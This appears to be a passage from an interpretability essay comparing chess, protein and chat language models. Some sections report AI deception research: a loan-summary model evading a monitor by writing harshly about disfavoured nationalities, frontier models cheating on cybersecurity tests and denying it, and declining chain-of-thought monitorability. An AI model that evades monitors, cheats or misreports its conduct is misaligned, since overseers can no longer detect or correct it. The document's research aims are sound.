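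The outcome of steering is easier to check in a folding network than in a language model. DSSP applies the same rules to every structure, so anyone can repeat the measurement. Yang et al. and Ong et al. used language models as judges. Ong et al. had a judge from a different model family rescore some of the answers, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. The scores were therefore consistent, but two language models can share a bias.

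However, DSSP can only confirm that the predicted structure contains a hairpin. The amino acids haven't changed, so a laboratory would presumably still find a helix, which means that successful steering has made ESMFold's prediction worse. With a chat model, people can read the steered answer and decide whether it is better than the original.

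## Differences that make the comparison with chat models unequal

The comparison is unequal for other reasons besides the different standards for successful steering. Some differences make chess and protein networks look easier to interpret than they are, and others help the researchers who study chat models.

### Size

The Leela network with evidence of look-ahead has 109 million parameters, while Ma and Rui looked for rhyme planning in language models with up to 70 billion. A smaller network has fewer parts to search, which should make the chess network easier to interpret. The difference in size between protein networks and language models is much smaller.

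| Approximate parameters | Chess and protein networks studied | Language models studied |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 million | Smallest ESM-2, Maia-2 | Smallest of Harrasse and colleagues' models |
| 100 million | Leela | GPT-2 small |
| 1 billion | ESM-2 (650 million), ESM-3 (1.4 billion) | Llama-3.2-1B |
| 2 to 3 billion | ESM-2 (3 billion) | Gemma-2-2B |
| 6 billion | ESMC | GPT-J |
| 15 billion | Largest ESM-2 | Qwen3-14B |
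| 20 billion and above | None | GPT-NeoX, Gemma-3-27B, models of up to 70 billion |

Published results for language models of Leela's size measure different things from the chess results. Autoencoders trained on GPT-2 had almost no dead features, and graphs traced through its transcoders had replacement scores of about 0.8, but nobody has published either figure for Leela. Planning results exist for Leela but not for language models of its size. The smallest model that Hanna and Ameisen tested is more than five times Leela's size, and it always wrote "a", even before "accountant", so a language model as small as Leela may have no planning to find.

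Networks of equal size can also differ greatly in ability. In *Chessformer*, a version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters predicts 55.4% of human players' moves, and GPT-3.5, listed at 175 billion parameters, predicts 53.7%. Maia-3 does slightly better with one 35,000th of the parameters because it only has to learn chess. Leela likewise uses all of its 109 million parameters for chess, while GPT-2 uses about as many for text on all kinds of subjects.

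Larger networks do better on some tests and worse on others. The 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 matched more than twice as many biological labels as the smallest ESM-2, but Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders reconstructed Claude less accurately than they did a small 18-layer model. Leela's small size therefore probably helps when researchers try to account for all of its computation, but may hurt when they count the concepts it represents.

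### Answer keys

A program can check whether a bishop is pinned, and a database can show whether an amino acid binds zinc. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied board games because nobody has a list of the features an autoencoder should find in ordinary text. They used small networks with a language model's architecture, trained only on written records of chess or Othello games. For chess, they wrote their own list, with 768 statements such as "there is a white knight on f3" and a further set about strategy. They acknowledge that such a list depends on what researchers already expect to find.

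*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception, which it defines as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an answer deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

In one example, a model summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model had worked out how to hide the information or had simply acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people.

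Chess also has no ground truth for how a network chooses its moves. Lichess supplies the third move of a puzzle, so Jenner and colleagues could check a probe's predictions of it, but no database records whether Leela worked through the moves or recognised a pattern. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, likewise note that there is no ground truth for how a model reaches its decisions.

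The proposed tests are also similar. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. One can see whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical, to find out whether it is deliberately misleading the owner or repeating a trick that works. Jenner's examples suggested a similar test for Leela, in which researchers change what the network has encountered and see whether its behaviour adapts.

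Researchers can check many questions about language models against known answers, such as those involving sums, state capitals and rhymes. Asking whether a chess network represents a pin and whether a chat model is lying compares an easy question with a hard one, regardless of how the networks differ.

Checking chess features against known answers can also make them look worse than language model features. Lin and colleagues used rules to find how many cases their features miss. Nobody can write such a rule for flattery, so a flattery feature can't be tested the same way.

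### Knowing where to look

Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would store a future move on the squares involved in it, because Leela's output stage scores each move from two squares. They could patch 960 combinations of square and layer, and they used the guess to choose which square to watch in each puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues had a related advantage because Leela computes its policy from all 64 squares. The logit lens therefore reads everything that contributes to the move, while in a language model it decodes from a single token.

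This advantage comes more from the architecture than from chess. Some chess networks represent a position by the sequence of moves that led to it, and the networks of Karvonen and colleagues take the text of the game as input, so no token stands for the square h4. A probe can still recover the board from their activations. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that looking for planning in such a network would probably be harder, partly because the probe recovers the board only imperfectly.

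In folding networks, it is even clearer where to look. A researcher who wants to know how ESMFold represents the distance between the 10th and 50th amino acids can look at the activations for that pair. Language researchers have a similar starting point when they study rhyming couplets, because the end of the first line is an obvious place to look for a plan for the second. They have no such starting point when they study a chat model's honesty.

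Leela's design also creates difficulties. It includes a component called smolgen, which uses the whole board position to adjust every head's attention pattern. Jenner and colleagues expect this to make the patterns much harder to explain. Leela's feed-forward layers are also a third of the usual width relative to the rest of the network, so Leela is unusually dependent on attention, which most circuit tracing in language models leaves out.

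### Chosen positions and chosen prompts

In the look-ahead study, the researchers kept 2.5% of their puzzles. They chose only puzzles that Leela solves, because a network that fails a puzzle may not represent the winning line at all. Jenner adds in the team's online announcement that the first results, on ordinary tactical puzzles, were very noisy and the effects often small. The results became cleaner as soon as the team discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. Leela had not changed, so much of the clarity came from the choice of positions.

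Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs of look-ahead in 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong, so the signs don't depend on Leela solving the puzzle. But these puzzles had passed nearly the same difficulty filters, so it is still unknown how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

Studies of chat models select their cases too. The cases that Lindsey and colleagues published are successes. Selection makes both sets of results look better, but readers can correct for it more easily in the chess study, where a program applied explicit filters and the averages include puzzles that passed them even when patching had no effect.

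### Reading and questioning a chat model

Researchers who study a chat model can read everything it reads and writes. For example, they can write a line that ends in "grab it" and see at once that "rabbit" rhymes with it. Hunklinger and Ferruz point out that people can't interpret biological sequences directly, and Lu and colleagues needed a program to determine whether a helix had become a hairpin. Chess is somewhere in between, because any player can read a position, but some of AlphaZero's sacrifices puzzled grandmasters.

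A chat model can also answer questions about itself. Smith and colleagues mention a detection method that asks a model follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?" But a model's answers are least reliable about its own misconduct, where they matter most. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

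Hunklinger and Ferruz suggest that models trained on both proteins and English might eventually explain themselves as well. RumiFold already answers questions about proteins in English, but a correct answer that a protein binds calcium doesn't show how RumiFold reached it.

Many chat models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity for safety, because a monitor can search the text for an intent to misbehave. They also warn that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The text can partly make up for the lack of verified labels for deception. Smith and colleagues consider labels taken from written reasoning sound for the models of late 2025, but they doubt that this will always be enough.

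During 2026, models' written reasoning became a less complete guide to how they reach their answers. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limited control as reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning text will struggle to hide anything from a monitor.

By November the outlook for monitoring models' reasoning was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect but conclude that the reasoning of more capable models will be harder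 to monitor.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from tests of leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This matters because developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

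Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. This training improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this decline.

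A full chess engine records its deliberation in the tree of moves it searched. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's tree to find concepts. The tree records exactly which lines the engine examined and how often, so it can't mislead in the way a chat model's account of its reasoning can. But it doesn't explain why the network favoured those lines, and the look-ahead experiments didn't use the search.

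Researchers who study language models also start with better tools. Jenner's team had to build its own software for recording and changing Leela's activations. Jenner began with no interpretability experience and worked on the project full-time for three to four months. Chess results might look considerably better if researchers put as much work into interpreting chess networks as Anthropic has put into interpreting Claude.

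### The argument that chess is easier

Jenner told Filan that his team's findings were "unusually clean" because chess is such a simple domain, and that similar work on language models "seems much harder". His argument depends on three premises:

1. Chess is a simple domain compared with human text.
2. A network trained on a simple domain will contain more explicit algorithms, which are easier to detect.
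3. The evidence of look-ahead in Leela was clean for this reason, and not because of how the researchers chose their positions.

His own announcement counts against the last premise, because the evidence wasn't clean until the team filtered the puzzles. The second premise has some support from work on Sokoban, a much simpler game than chess. Taufeeque and colleagues explained more of how a network plans in that game. But a comparison between two games suggests that simple tasks are easier to interpret, and language models perform simple tasks too, such as carrying a rhyme from one line to the next.

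Jenner also gave the interview before Lindsey and colleagues published their evidence of planning in Claude, so the case for his conclusion is weaker now.

### The argument that proteins are harder

Hunklinger and Ferruz don't rank the two kinds of network, but their points suggest that protein models are harder to interpret than language models. A feature can't explain anything until a person recognises what it represents. People can't read protein sequences, and biologists know only part of the "grammar" that might govern them. A protein language model may therefore rely on rules that nobody would recognise, while a language model's rules concern text that people understand.

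Hunklinger and Ferruz add that a network that has learned a more general rule might not need the familiar patterns that researchers test for. The network could then contain a feature for a known binding motif but make little use of it in its predictions.

People who can read a text may not recognise the rules a network applies to it. Most people speak their first language fluently but can state few of its rules. Gemma's word for a one-sentence answer, "lack", made no sense to people as a definition, even though it worked on two models.

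In Simon and Zou's sample, features that match no database label were not much harder to describe than those that do, although the test of the descriptions was lenient. This suggests that unfamiliar biology is not the main obstacle to interpreting protein networks. Unrecognised rules may still be common, but there is little evidence so far that they make protein networks harder to interpret than language models.

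### The argument that they are about as hard

Jenner had expected to need new techniques for Leela, but he says in the announcement that two standard methods, activation patching and probing, were enough to find look-ahead. He also says his team made little progress on how the look-ahead works. Language-model researchers are in a similar position with rhymes, where they know which tokens and attention heads matter in a few models but not the whole procedure. One could conclude, though Jenner doesn't, that the networks are about equally hard to interpret, since the same methods got about as far in both.

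The weakest step in the comparison is inferring similar difficulty from similar results. If a newcomer got as far with Leela in a few months as experienced teams got with language models, Leela was probably easier to interpret. But the questions also differed. Carrying a rhyme forward is simpler than checking whether a sacrifice works, which would make Leela's look-ahead harder to interpret.

The methods may also impose a limit. Patching can show where information matters in almost any network, but it rarely shows what the network does with it. Patching could therefore produce equally incomplete maps of two networks even if one is much harder to interpret. The argument shows that the methods are general, but not that the networks are equally hard to interpret.

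### A fair test

Karvonen and colleagues' study comes close to a template. Their chess and Othello networks had identical architectures, with eight layers, eight attention heads and 512 activations per token. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders on the same layer of each network. Their main score, coverage, takes every statement $g$ on the list $G$ and finds the feature that detects it best:

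$$\operatorname{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ counts feature $i$ as on when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. If the list has two statements and the best features for them have F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.5, coverage is 0.7.

Even the chess and Othello networks can't be compared directly for difficulty. The chess network learned from 16 million human games, and the Othello network from 20 million games of random legal moves. Chess also has 768 possible statements about which piece stands on which square, while Othello has 128 about its discs.

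A fairer experiment would train the same architecture separately on English text, chess games and protein sequences, with the same number of tokens for each. Researchers would fit autoencoders with identical settings, after subtracting the average activations to prevent dead features. They would use equally long lists of concepts, matched for how common the concepts are, and compute every label with a program. For English, a label might record whether a quotation is still open.

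Coverage also needs a baseline, because some concepts are easy to detect without any learning. If $\operatorname{Cov}_0$ is the coverage from a network with random weights, a comparable score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov} - \operatorname{Cov}_0}{1 - \operatorname{Cov}_0}.$$

Suppose chess scored 0.60 with a baseline of 0.20, and proteins scored 0.55 with a baseline of 0.10. Both would have an adjusted score of 0.50, so chess would appear to lead only because its concepts are easier to detect.

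Matching the difficulty of causal questions is harder, but Jenner's filter offers a way. Researchers would also train a much smaller network in each domain, keeping the ratio of large to small the same across domains. They would then study only cases that the large network gets right and the small one gets wrong. A case would count as difficult if solving it took the larger network, whether the answer was a chess move, a hidden amino acid or the next word.

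Teams with equal experience would get the same tools and the same number of hours to explain each network's behaviour on these cases. Other people would use the explanations to predict the effects of new interventions, and a control group would predict them from the inputs and outputs alone. The control group matters most for English, since anyone can guess how a sentence might continue without knowing anything about the network.

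A network small enough for this experiment could not hold a conversation, so the result would apply to language models but not necessarily to chat models. To study chat models, researchers could ask one model to choose chess moves, complete protein sequences and write couplets, which would keep size, architecture and tools the same. This wouldn't test the effect of training without human text. But if the model's chess turned out to be no easier to explain than its couplets, Leela's clear results would be more likely to have come from its board-shaped input and the selected puzzles than from chess itself.
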